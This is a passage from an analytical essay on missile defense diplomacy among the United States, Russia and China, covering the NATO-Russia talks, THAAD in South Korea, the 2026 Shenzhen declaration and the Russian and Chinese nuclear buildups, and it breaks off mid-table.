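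At Lisbon in November 2010, NATO and Russia agreed to cooperate on missile defense. They would assess missile threats together, resume joint exercises on theater defenses, and study how their systems might work together. They had not settled what form the cooperation would take. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, proposed dividing the sky into sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia.

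Medvedev's plan would have limited NATO's defenses, since NATO would have had no reason to build interceptors that could reach into the Russian sector. The plan would also have left some NATO members relying on Russia to protect them. NATO wanted two separate systems that exchanged data, which would have given Russia more information about NATO's defenses but left NATO free to build what it liked.

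After the sector plan failed, Moscow concentrated on getting a legally binding guarantee that the European system would not be aimed at its nuclear forces. It also wanted technical criteria covering the number, speed and location of the interceptors and the reach of the radars. These criteria mattered more than the legal form, because a treaty that only declared the system harmless to Russia would still have been an assurance, and the two sides could have argued endlessly about whether a given interceptor violated it. Russia could have checked compliance with a maximum interceptor speed by watching American tests with its own radars.

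The Obama administration offered to put the assurance in writing as a political statement, and NATO did so at its Chicago summit in May 2012. The administration would not accept criteria, partly because nobody knew how many missiles Iran would have in ten years or how far they would fly. A ceiling on the defenses that suited Iran's arsenal in 2012 might have left Europe exposed in 2022. Russia might have proposed a ceiling that rose as Iran's arsenal grew, but the two governments would then have had to agree on what missiles Iran had.

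American domestic politics gave a treaty limiting interceptors almost no chance in any case. New START did not limit them, and the Senate still approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed. Several senators had nearly rejected it over a sentence in the preamble that linked offensive and defensive weapons. To win them over, Obama wrote to the Senate's leaders that he planned to deploy all four phases of the missile defense system in Europe.

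Congress also resisted measures that placed no limits on missile defense, such as sharing information. Its defense act for 2012 restricted the release of sensitive missile defense data to Russia. In March 2012, near an open microphone in Seoul, Obama told Medvedev that the missile defense issue could be solved but that he needed "space," and that he would have more flexibility after his last election. His opponents treated the remark as proof of a secret concession. For Moscow, it was evidence that Obama was willing to compromise but did not expect to be able to defend a compromise to American voters.

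In April 2013, Obama reportedly proposed to Putin that their two countries exchange information about their missile defenses under an executive agreement, which a president can sign without the Senate. The agreement would not have limited those defenses, and a later president could have dropped it.

### The Moscow conference and the canceled interceptor

In May 2012 Russia's defense ministry invited American, NATO and other officials to a conference in Moscow to argue its technical case. Russian officers showed computer simulations in which the later SM-3s, fired from Poland or from ships in northern waters, caught Russian missiles on their way to the United States. The Americans replied that the interceptors would be too slow and launch too late. Whether an interceptor can catch a missile depends mostly on its speed and how soon after the missile's launch the defender can fire, and the two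 sides assumed different values for both.

Two sides can work together on a dispute of that kind, and this was probably the best chance anyone had to narrow it. But General Nikolai Makarov, chief of the Russian General Staff, also said at the conference that Russia might strike the European sites preemptively if the situation worsened. His threat got far more attention than the simulations and made it harder for any American official to recommend a concession.

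Ten months later, on March 15, 2013, the new defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, canceled the SM-3 IIB, the weapon at the center of the argument. This effectively met much of Russia's technical demand, since the remaining versions, launched from Poland, were too slow to catch Russian ICBMs. Within days, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the cancellation was no concession and that Russia's objections stood.

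Ryabkov had grounds for his reply, even if it looks ungracious. The United States had accepted no limit on its defenses and could revive the missile whenever it liked. In the same speech, Hagel had announced 14 more interceptors for Alaska in response to North Korean threats. At four interceptors per warhead, the increase from 30 to 44 meant the United States could engage 11 warheads instead of 7. Alaska is also better placed than Poland for intercepting Russian missiles. The additions were trivial compared with Russia's arsenal, but less so compared with China's.

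Hagel's spokesman said the decisions were "in no way about Russia." The Pentagon had other reasons, including technical problems and cuts by Congress. But Republicans were also watching for signs that Obama was trading away missile defense, so officials had reason to deny Russian influence even if there had been some. The politics that ruled out a treaty therefore also kept Washington from getting credit for its restraint. Obama had also gone back on the assurance he gave the Senate 27 months earlier, in 2010, that he would build the fourth phase.

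Talks continued without result until Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, when NATO suspended practical cooperation.

### The Iran condition

Unlike other American assurances, the one Obama gave in Prague in April 2009 named a circumstance that would change the policy. He said that if the Iranian threat were eliminated, "the driving force for missile defense construction in Europe will be removed." This gave Russia a reason to help with Iran and everyone a way to test whether the system was really about Iran.

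On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China and three European powers to restrict its nuclear program. The agreement seemed to put Obama's Prague statement to the test, and Lavrov reminded reporters of that statement the same day. Russia held that Obama's condition had been met and that Washington had no honest reason to keep building missile defenses.

American and NATO officials answered that the agreement covered Iran's nuclear program but not its missiles, which could still hit NATO territory with conventional warheads. NATO also said its defense was not directed at any one country. The site in Romania began operating in May 2016, and construction of the site in Poland began the next day.

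The Prague speech supports the American reading. Obama had spoken of Iran's "nuclear and ballistic missile activity," and only the nuclear activity had changed. The nuclear restrictions were also due to loosen after ten to fifteen years, about as long as it takes to plan and build such a site. But Russia's reading had some basis too. The main reason to spend billions of dollars stopping a handful of missiles is that they might carry nuclear warheads, and American officials were telling skeptics that the agreement had closed off Iran's routes to a bomb.

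Obama had not defined the threat, named anyone to judge whether it had ended, or promised to stop building if it did. Gates's 2007 offer to wait for "concrete proof" left the same things unsettled. A narrower condition, such as tying the Polish site to the range of the missiles Iran tested, might have worked better because Russia and the United States could both have checked it by satellite. Instead, each government could claim after 2015 that Obama's words supported its position, and Russia could quote them as evidence of bad faith. After President Trump left the nuclear agreement in May 2018, it mattered little whether the agreement had removed the threat.

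### THAAD in South Korea

Washington mostly repeated its assurance to China in policy reviews, official briefings and meetings between experts, and said it was willing to talk. It never offered China monitors, shared command or a delay. According to Zhao's 2020 report, American officials felt that their efforts had met "closed door after closed door." Chinese officials had watched the talks with Russia and concluded that if such a strong nuclear power could not get its concerns addressed, China had little hope.

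Zhao thinks the Chinese drew the wrong lesson, because the United States did give up both the Polish interceptors and the SM-3 IIB. But the United States had publicly denied that its decision on the SM-3 IIB had anything to do with Russia, so China could hardly have learned from it that talking to the Americans works.

The most serious dispute with China was over a single Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery, which the United States and South Korea announced in July 2016 that they would deploy. THAAD intercepts short- to intermediate-range missiles near the end of their flight, and its interceptors cannot reach an ICBM passing overhead to the United States. World Politics Review's *As China Ponders BMD Options, U.S. Must Consider Responses* recounted that China's ambassador and then its defense minister had objected to the deployment long before the decision. The Chinese and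 Russian presidents addressed missile defense in a joint statement in June 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

China's technical worry was about the radar. Wu (2015), in *Stabilizing China-U.S. Nuclear Dynamics*, explained how it might help the interceptors in Alaska:

1. A Chinese missile releases its warhead and its decoys soon after its engines stop.
2. Decoys weigh much less than a warhead, so letting one go changes the missile's speed by less.
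3. A radar close enough to watch can measure those changes and work out which object is the warhead.
4. It passes this information to the radars and interceptors defending the United States, and the decoys no longer protect the warhead.

American and South Korean officials replied that the radar would operate in terminal mode, guiding THAAD's own interceptors. Its range in that mode is about 600 to 800 kilometers, while estimates for its other setting, forward-based mode, go as high as about 2,000 kilometers.

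The curve of the Earth limits what it can see even then. A radar can detect an object at distance *d* only if the object is higher than about *d*² ÷ (2 × 6,371 km). For a missile launched 1,500 kilometers away, roughly the distance from the battery to central China, that gives

1,500² ÷ 12,742 ≈ 177 km

At a distance of 2,000 kilometers, the Earth's curvature hides anything below an altitude of about 314 kilometers. An ICBM's engines stop at an altitude of around 200 kilometers or more, so in forward-based mode the radar might well detect the decoys leaving a missile launched from central China. In terminal mode it would detect nothing at that distance. Wu's mechanism is plausible, but only if the United States used the radar in a way it said it would not, which it could do because the same equipment can work in either mode. The American explanation described US plans accurately but did not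 restrict them.

The United States also had two radars of the same type in Japan, so the one in South Korea added less than Chinese commentary suggested. In 2016, American officials offered to explain what THAAD could and could not do. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that the system was a strategic matter, not just a technical one. Zhao wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese experts' concerns about the radar were "not unfounded" but that Beijing should join talks and get an accurate idea of the effect.

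Wu proposed a way to test whether the THAAD battery was only for defending South Korea. South Korea could accept the interceptors but connect them to a radar it already had, the Israeli-made Green Pine. Decoys fall behind warheads in the atmosphere, so a terminal defense does not need a radar that can tell them apart in space. Wu reasoned that if the battery had no other purpose, Washington would lose little by agreeing. The swap would have been harder than he suggested, because engineers had built THAAD around its own radar. A substitute might have made the defense less effective, so an American refusal would have been weak evidence that the battery had another purpose.

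The United States installed the THAAD battery and its radar in South Korea in the spring of 2017. China punished South Korea by cutting off group tourism and closing most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the company that had provided the land. In October the South Korean government said it had no plans to accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile defense network, or enter a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. This was more than Washington had ever offered China, but it was only a statement, and in 2022 the government of a new South Korean president said it was not bound by it.

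Zhao found that each side wrongly thought the other was insincere. Chinese officials believed that the Americans knew the radar threatened China and were pretending otherwise, while American officials believed that the Chinese knew it was harmless and wanted to drive a wedge between Washington and Seoul. Technical experts might have corrected both beliefs, but they never examined the disagreement together. Zhao thinks they have to do this before political leaders commit themselves, and by 2016 Xi Jinping had already condemned the deployment.

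### Why Washington would not acknowledge mutual vulnerability

Chinese experts wanted the United States to begin with a political statement acknowledging mutual vulnerability. This would mean accepting that China can retaliate against American cities and promising not to try to take that ability away. The United States had accepted mutual vulnerability with the Soviet Union in the preamble and terms of the ABM Treaty, but it has been reluctant to acknowledge it with China.

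The United States has been reluctant to acknowledge that it is vulnerable to Chinese missiles, partly because of its allies. Japan relies on the United States to risk nuclear war on its behalf, and might doubt that promise if Washington declared its own cities exposed. Brad Roberts, who had written the 2003 study of China's reaction and then served in Obama's Pentagon, said in 2013 that such an acknowledgment is not "something Japan wants to hear." The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *Mutual Vulnerability with China a Reality, Not a Choice* that Americans are vulnerable whether or not their government admits it. Wu (2014) agreed, and blamed the reluctance on American strategists who hoped to gain the ability to disarm China.

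The Obama administration compromised by promising to maintain "strategic stability" with China while avoiding the other phrase. Zhao judged that this did not change China's overall suspicion but gave the two governments a framework for discussing missile defense and other military questions.

If vulnerability is simply a fact, acknowledging it to China would only confirm it and would not limit any weapons. The acknowledgment's value would be as evidence that US aims are limited, since a president would have to accept complaints from Tokyo to make it. But the prospect of those complaints also gives a president with limited aims a good reason to stay silent. The debate was still going on when Pacific Forum (2022) published essays on both sides.

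### Wu's bargain and Zhao's smaller steps

Two Chinese scholars tried to design something more substantial. In *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, Wu (2013) suggested that the United States adopt a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons or something similar, accept mutual vulnerability, and accept limits on missile defense and Conventional Prompt Global Strike. In return, China would promise not to enlarge its stockpile, announce an upper limit on its warheads, describe how its nuclear missiles differ from its conventional ones, and confirm that it had no tactical nuclear weapons. Wu summarized the central exchange elsewhere: the United States would keep its defense no more effective than the North Korean threat required, and China would not enlarge its arsenal.

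This bargain is attractive because it would turn the American assurance into a limit. If the defense really was for North Korea, the United States would give up nothing it wanted. But rough numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the United States keeps four interceptors for every North Korean missile, as in the earlier calculations, and China limits itself to 60 single-warhead missiles, a figure chosen only for illustration. China is certain to get a warhead through only if more of its warheads survive a first strike than the United States can engage.

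| North Korean missiles | Interceptors allowed | Chinese warheads that must survive | Share of a 60-missile force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 11 | 18% |
| 20 | 80 | 21 | 35% |
| 50 | 200 | 51 | 85% |

China could probably accept the first row. In the third, it would have agreed to freeze its own arsenal while the growth of North Korea's allowed the United States to build a defense against both. Wu proposed limiting the interceptors' quality as well as their number, so that they could stop North Korea's simple missiles but not China's more advanced ones. In 2020 Zhao was still recommending that the United States study whether this was technically possible.

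China's half of the bargain was also hard to verify. Wu acknowledged that China kept everything about its nuclear forces secret to protect them. The United States could count silos by satellite, but not warheads in storage. Without inspections, a Chinese promise not to build more warheads would have been the kind of assurance that Beijing refused to accept from Washington.

In 2015 Wu added that China should say openly what would make it build more missiles, including powerful radars near China, more interceptors able to engage its missiles, and new ways of using interceptors that made it easier to tell warheads from decoys. China could give this warning without an agreement, and it might have shown Congress how China would respond to extra interceptors. Neither government took up the bargain. By 2024 the bargain would also have covered less of the problem, because *U.S. strategy of damage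 limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) also examined American preparations to hunt submarines and a space-based system for tracking moving vehicles.

In 2020, Zhao considered limits on interceptors or radars unrealistic and expected even simple exchanges of information to be hard, so he proposed that each country do some of the work alone. China would decide how many warheads it needs to deliver, estimate how many would survive an attack, and determine how well a defense must perform before it counts as a threat. Without these figures, its strategists could not tell a proportionate response from an excessive one, and the arms industry had an interest in excess. China could keep the figures secret. Zhao wanted the United States to study how far it could separate defenses against North Korea from those that affect China, and to invite Chinese experts to take part.

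The two countries could then assess North Korea's missiles together, a modest version of the joint threat assessment that Putin had proposed for Iran. Zhao also suggested that Washington not insist on equal disclosure at first, because the weaker side has more to lose from openness. His boldest idea was an American no-first-use policy toward China, or a private understanding to that effect. A shield is much less threatening to China if the United States will not strike first.

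That last step depends on China believing the pledge, which the United States could break in the half hour a missile takes to arrive. The pledge would still be somewhat more informative than another assurance about rogue states, because it would upset allies and require changes to war plans. The research and expert meetings are easier to arrange and carry little risk. They could correct mistakes such as the idea that THAAD's interceptors threaten Chinese ICBMs, but Beijing could not learn from them what the United States would build in ten years.

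### The Shenzhen declaration

On November 19, 2026, nine months after New START expired, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Three of its four points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. In the fourth, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

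Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence about nuclear war 41 years earlier. They did so at a summit where neither gave way in their argument over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. A government can sincerely believe that nobody should fight a nuclear war and still build missile defenses in case someone does.

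The declaration commits the three leaders to "maintaining strategic stability," the phrase Russia and China had used in 2025 to criticize Golden Dome. It does not mention missile defense, so each leader could sign without changing position. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reported that Trump opened the meeting by talking about how to "reduce the number of nuclear weapons on Earth," but the declaration sets no numbers or ceilings and provides for no inspections. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

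According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war positive and asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy." China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would keep in touch. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with what they had signed.

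## Russia's response, and whether its fears were sincere

When Putin signed the Shenzhen declaration in November 2026, Russia was still trying to finish several nuclear weapons that he had presented in 2018 as its answer to American missile defenses. If Russian leaders really feared for their nuclear deterrent, the United States failed to reassure them. But if they mainly found missile defense a useful complaint, better assurances would not have helped.

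### The speech of March 1, 2018

Putin presented the weapons in his annual address to parliament, less than three weeks before a presidential election. He said Russia was creating them in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the defenses that followed, according to the text reprinted in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. He listed sites in Alaska, California, Romania and Poland, along with 35 American warships. He also complained that New START was losing its value, because both sides were cutting their nuclear forces while the United States added interceptors without limit. If Russia did nothing, he said, eventually "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted."

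The United States was nowhere near being able to do that. At four interceptors per warhead, engaging the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia would take 6,200 interceptors, and GMD had 44. Putin told the same audience that Russia had fitted all its ICBMs with "highly effective but modestly priced" means of getting past a defense. His warning makes sense only if it was about what the United States might build later.

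Putin said that when Russia warned it would have to improve its strike weapons, the Americans answered that their defenses were not directed at Russia, that Russia could do as it pleased, and that they would assume its new weapons were not directed at them. He thought they took this attitude because they expected Russia to stay too poor to rebuild its forces. He said Russia had announced a successful test of a new glider in 2004 mainly to bring the Americans to the table, but "nobody wanted to listen to us. So listen now."

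In DW's *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up*, an analyst named Spahn interpreted this as a demand that Russia be recognized as an equal partner and world power. State Department spokeswoman Heather Nauert replied that Russia had been developing destabilizing weapons for more than a decade, in violation of its treaty obligations. Her timeline is consistent with Putin's account, since the United States had left the ABM Treaty almost sixteen years earlier.

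### Four ways around a defense

In *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, Cooper counted six weapons in the speech. All but two of them, a laser and the air-launched Kinzhal missile, are weapons for striking the United States from Russia.

| Weapon | Earliest known work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | About 2010 | Two successful flight tests; one silo possibly loaded |
| Avangard, a glider | 1980s | 12 deployed |
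| Burevestnik, a cruise missile | Tests from 2016 | In testing; deployment expected in 2028 |
| Poseidon, a torpedo | Publicly known by 2015 | In testing; delivery to the navy planned for 2027 |

Sarmat is meant to overwhelm a defense or go around it. It can carry about ten warheads as well as decoys, so a single missile could use up nearly all of GMD's interceptors. It also has the range to fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from a direction the interceptors in Alaska were not built to cover. Putin said its engines burn only briefly, which would leave space-based interceptors less time to reach it.

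The missile has had a poor test record. It flew successfully in April 2022, but the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* lists at least three failures between then and its second success, on May 12, 2026. One failure wrecked the test silo. Russia had built its previous heavy missile with Ukrainian companies, and after the break with them, Russian engineers practically had to start again, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Russia plans to put the first regiment on duty at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of 2026 (Janes, 2026). *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, found signs in a June satellite image that crews there may already have loaded one missile.

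Avangard is a nuclear-armed boost-glide weapon. It spends most of its flight too low for GMD and SM-3 kill vehicles, which work only in space, and its turns make its path hard to predict. It still launches on a rocket, so a space-based interceptor could in principle attack it in the boost phase like any other missile. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes two regiments armed with the glider, which is mounted on converted Soviet missiles, though the second regiment may not be fully operational.

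Burevestnik is powered by a small nuclear reactor, which would let it fly for many thousands of kilometers. It flies low, where the curve of the Earth hides it from distant radars, and it could take a long route around defended areas. Interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot hit it, but fighters or air defense missiles might shoot it down if they found it in time. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites a count of at least 13 tests since 2016, with two partial successes. An accident during the program killed five scientists in 2019. The first successful long flight appears to have taken place on October 21, 2025. *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (The Insider, 2026) reports that both aircraft Russia uses to track missile tests arrived at its Arctic test site in August 2026, a possible sign of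 another flight.

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo for use against coastal targets, avoids missile defenses by traveling underwater. It reportedly has a very large warhead. The Arms Control Association quotes Putin's announcement on October 29, 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo's reactor had then started, for the first time in such a test. One submarine built to carry the torpedoes has been in service since 2022, and Russia launched a second in November 2025.

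Putin announced that same month that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment. But Kristensen and colleagues did not consider Poseidon operational in March 2026, and only four of the nine launcher garages at Burevestnik's suspected base were finished. His claims that the weapons are invincible also call for some caution. Russia described Kinzhal, the only one of the six with a long combat record, as impossible to intercept, but Ukraine says it has intercepted it.

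### The offer to keep New START's limits

Russia stopped exchanging data with the United States when Putin suspended its participation in New START in 2023, but both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty was due to expire on February 5, 2026. On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe its main numerical limits for one more year, provided the United States did the same and took no steps that would upset the balance of deterrence.

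In the Kremlin transcript *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025), he told his officials to watch American plans to expand missile defense, "including preparations for the deployment of interceptors in outer space." He said that carrying out such plans could nullify Russia's efforts to keep the limits, and that Russia would respond.

Putin's offer included no inspections or data exchanges, so it was partly a limit the United States could verify and partly an assurance. American satellites could count Russia's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States would have had to take Russia's word on warheads, much as it had asked Russia to take its word on the future of missile defense.

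Liang (2025) reported in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that the United States had not formally responded to Russia's proposal by October. After the treaty expired, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal." Russian officials said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

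The offer is some evidence that Putin worried about space-based interceptors, which would be the first American defense with a chance of affecting even a large Russian force. But he also gave up little by making it. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the war in Ukraine may have slowed the replacement of Russia's ICBMs by taking up industrial capacity, which would also make it hard for Russia to expand its arsenal quickly. And if the limits collapsed, Putin could blame the United States.

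### What each explanation predicts

Kristensen and colleagues think fear partly explains Russia's new weapons. They describe a "long-held conviction" among Russian leaders that American missile defense is a real future risk to Russia's ability to retaliate. They list other motives, including parity with the United States, national prestige and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces.

Skeptics give fear much less weight. Keith Payne, a founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, has long disputed McNamara's idea that one side's weapons drive the other's. Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military, has pointed out that Russia builds its own missile defenses while condemning American ones. In this view, Moscow used the issue to divide NATO, to justify weapons it wanted anyway, and to gain a say over what the alliance did in Eastern Europe.

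The two explanations make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| Subject | If Moscow feared for its deterrent | If missile defense was mainly a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| The withdrawal in 2001 | Alarm | Little concern until complaining became useful |
| Interceptors in Europe | Objections fade if the interceptors cannot reach Russian missiles | Objections continue |
| New weapons | Work begins after 2002 | Work begins earlier, for other reasons |
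| Spending | Goes to forces that would survive an attack and get past a defense | Follows other military or industrial interests |
| Deployed warheads | Rise, unless a treaty prevents it | No rise linked to American defenses |

### Calm in 2001, anger over Europe

Putin's statement in 2001 that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia seems to support the skeptics. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* points out that his later complaints are inconsistent with it. If the loss of the treaty was as dangerous as he said in 2018, he should have been alarmed in 2001.

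But Putin was calm in 2001 because he trusted Russia's ability to get past a defense, and Russia soon acted to protect that ability. In 2002 it abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and in 2004 it tested the glider. The Carnegie Endowment says that Putin had already warned in 2001 of new nuclear weapons that would not follow a ballistic path, though his televised statement that December was much milder. He also had reason to hide any alarm, because Russia was weak and he wanted an agreement on warheads. His early calm therefore suggests that he did not fear the system Bush was about to build, but he may still have feared what might follow it.

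The skeptics' case is stronger on Europe. In 2013, Washington canceled the SM-3 IIB, the only interceptor still planned for the Polish site that might have caught Russian ICBMs, but Moscow kept objecting to the site. In the 2018 speech, Putin mentioned missile defenses alongside "bringing NATO infrastructure closer to the Russian border," a complaint that does not depend on what an interceptor can reach.

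A government that sincerely feared the sites might still have objected, because the United States could install faster interceptors there later and no agreement ruled that out. Russian officials also pointed out that the launchers in Romania and Poland are a land version of the ones American ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. That would be a reason to fear the sites even if their interceptors never hit anything, but Moscow's most frequent complaint was a different one, about Russia's deterrent.

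Medvedev's plan to divide the sky into sectors would have given Russia influence over the defense of Eastern Europe. Russia's later demand for limits on interceptors is harder to explain as a bid for such influence, because limits would have addressed the supposed danger to its missiles without giving it any role in NATO.

Giles's point about Russia's own defenses shows that Moscow did not object to missile defense in principle. The force table in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen et al., 2026) lists 68 nuclear-armed Gazelle interceptors, more than the 44 interceptors in GMD. But the Russian interceptors protect the area around Moscow, which the ABM Treaty allowed, and Russia has not built a nationwide defense. Objecting to a nationwide American defense while keeping a local one is self-serving, but it is consistent with the 1972 bargain.

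### Soviet origins and the money spent

Putin insisted in 2018 that the new weapons were not "left over from the Soviet Union," though he admitted that their designers had used some older ideas. Avangard drew heavily on such ideas, since Soviet engineers had started work on a glider in the 1980s. The program therefore began before Bush took office, but missile defense may still have influenced it, because Reagan was pursuing his Strategic Defense Initiative in the same decade.

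Sarmat replaces a missile that entered service in 1988, so Russia would have needed a new heavy ICBM whatever the United States did. American defenses may have affected Sarmat's design, particularly the number of warheads it carries and its ability to fly a southern route.

Burevestnik and Poseidon fit Putin's account better. Neither replaces an existing weapon, and each makes most sense as a way around defenses. Both are also slow. Poseidon, a torpedo, would need more than a day to cross an ocean, and the United States could launch every missile it had in that time. Poseidon would therefore be a poor weapon for a disarming attack, but much better for retaliating after one.

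Russia does not publish what these programs cost, so the forces it has built are the best available measure of its spending. Most of the effort went into ordinary missiles and submarines. In the 2018 speech, Putin listed 80 new ICBMs, 102 submarine-launched missiles and three missile submarines delivered in recent years, and said Russia had closed the gaps in its early-warning radars.

These purchases addressed the weaknesses that Lieber and Press had identified in 2006. By 2026 Russia had 198 mobile ICBMs, of which 180 carried about three warheads each. If an American attack destroyed everything except a quarter of the mobile missiles, the share that might normally have been in the field in 2006, about 140 warheads would survive. By the earlier formula, about 129 of them would get past GMD. The same assumption gave only about nine for Russia's forces in 2006.

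A government worried about its deterrent would have bought those missiles, but so would any government whose Soviet missiles were wearing out. The result also makes the two nuclear-powered weapons harder to justify, because if 129 warheads would get through, Russia didn't need a nuclear-powered cruise missile to defeat 44 interceptors. Either its leaders were insuring against a far larger American defense, or the projects continued for some other reason. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses one possible reason, which is that bureaucratic politics may be driving Burevestnik's development. Design bureaus and their patrons gain from a large project whether or not the country needs it, and missile defense would have given them a strong argument for funding.

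### Why warhead numbers stayed level

Russia's last official declaration under New START, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Independent estimates are higher because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, most of which the treaty did not count. Kristensen, Korda and Johns (2023), in *Nuclear Notebook*, estimated 1,674, and the 2026 estimate is 1,796. Part of that 7% increase may come from a new assumption that one more missile regiment is active. The State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the limit at times in 2024 but was highly confident that there had been no large increase.

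Russia could have feared American defenses and still stayed within the warhead limit. Extra warheads are the simplest way to overwhelm interceptors, but breaking the limit would have freed the United States to add warheads too. By staying within it, Russia could put its effort into weapons that get past defenses and keep spare warheads in reserve. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage and could raise its deployed total by as much as 60%. Loading bombers would take hours or days and submarines months, while changing the warheads on all its ICBMs could take several years.

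The steady numbers therefore suggest that Russia was not panicking about American defenses while New START lasted. They are weaker evidence of whether it feared future defenses. No treaty has prevented a Russian buildup since February 2026, but Russia has said it will keep to the old limits for now.

### What could still separate fear from pretext

The evidence does not fully fit either explanation. Russian leaders did not believe that the American defenses of 2002 or 2018 could stop a full Russian attack, and they had little military reason to keep treating the slower interceptors in Poland as a danger to their ICBMs. But they did prepare early, and at some expense, for a bigger American defense than the one they could see. A leader can sincerely distrust where a program is heading and still exaggerate the danger to split an alliance, win an election or fund a weapon. Podvig judged missile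 defense "largely irrelevant" to Russia's actual security, but Russian leaders may still have feared it, since governments sometimes fear things that outside experts think harmless.

To judge how much each motive mattered, historians would need the Russian General Staff's estimates of how many warheads would get through American defenses, and the arguments design bureaus used to win approval for their projects. Most of these documents are closed. American records of Putin's conversations help a little. They show that he pressed his public objections in private at Sochi in 2008, where he had no voters or allied governments to impress. But he was bargaining with Bush, so he still had a reason to overstate his concern.

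The United States could have learned more about whether Russia's fears were sincere by offering limits on interceptor speed and numbers that both sides could check. Russia would have had strong reasons to accept if it feared for its deterrent, but would probably have found a new objection if it wanted a grievance. Washington had its own reasons for refusing such limits, but as a result it never found out which motive Russia had.

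Events in 2027 may provide a weaker test. Putin has said he will decide then whether Russia will keep observing the old warhead limits, and American contractors are due to start launching test interceptors into space that year. If Russia begins loading its spare warheads as those tests succeed, it will be doing what Putin said in September 2025 it might do. Some doubt would remain, because by then he may have other reasons to want more warheads.

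## China's response, and how far missile defense explains its build-up

When Putin announced Russia's new weapons on television, he said they were a response to American missile defense. China has enlarged its arsenal much more than Russia has and said far less about why. When foreign researchers revealed its new missile silos in 2021, Chinese state media said they were windmills. Outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives mostly from the weapons, the timing of the build-up, and the writings of Chinese experts, many of whom did not seem to expect the build-up either.

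### From 20 missiles to 475 launchers

In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, all of them liquid-fueled DF-5s in fixed silos. A few years later the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, estimated that China had about 200 warheads in total.

China then added new types of weapon one at a time. Its first solid-fuel mobile ICBM, the DF-31, appeared in 2006, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The original version could not reach the continental United States, but the DF-31A, with a range of 11,200 kilometers, can reach most of it. China also fitted some DF-5s with up to five independently aimed warheads each. The DF-41, a larger mobile missile that can probably carry three, became operational in 2020. China now also has six missile submarines with 12 launch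 tubes each.

In March 2020 China began building three fields of silos for solid-fuel missiles in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Non-governmental researchers found them in satellite images the following year. China is also increasing its DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. In total, the 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs.

Estimates of China's warheads show that the rapid growth began late. The 2019 figure comes from *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), a study of Chinese-language sources.

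| Year | Estimated warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2006 | 200 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2019 | 290 | Zhang |
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | Over 400 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Pentagon |
| 2026 | 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

China now has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, by Kristensen and colleagues' count, though it may have assigned missiles to only a little over 300 of them. Those missiles could deliver more than 400 warheads. The Pentagon said in its newest report, from December 2025, that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this.

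The total of 620 depends partly on those silos. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos. The forces that outsiders can observe account for about 460 warheads, still more than twice as many as China had in 2006.

### What the new weapons add

By the earlier calculation, a first strike that destroyed 90% of China's 20 missiles would leave two warheads, and there would be a 12% chance that at least one got past the 44 American interceptors. The table applies the same strike and interceptors to larger forces.

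| Chinese force | Warheads surviving | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
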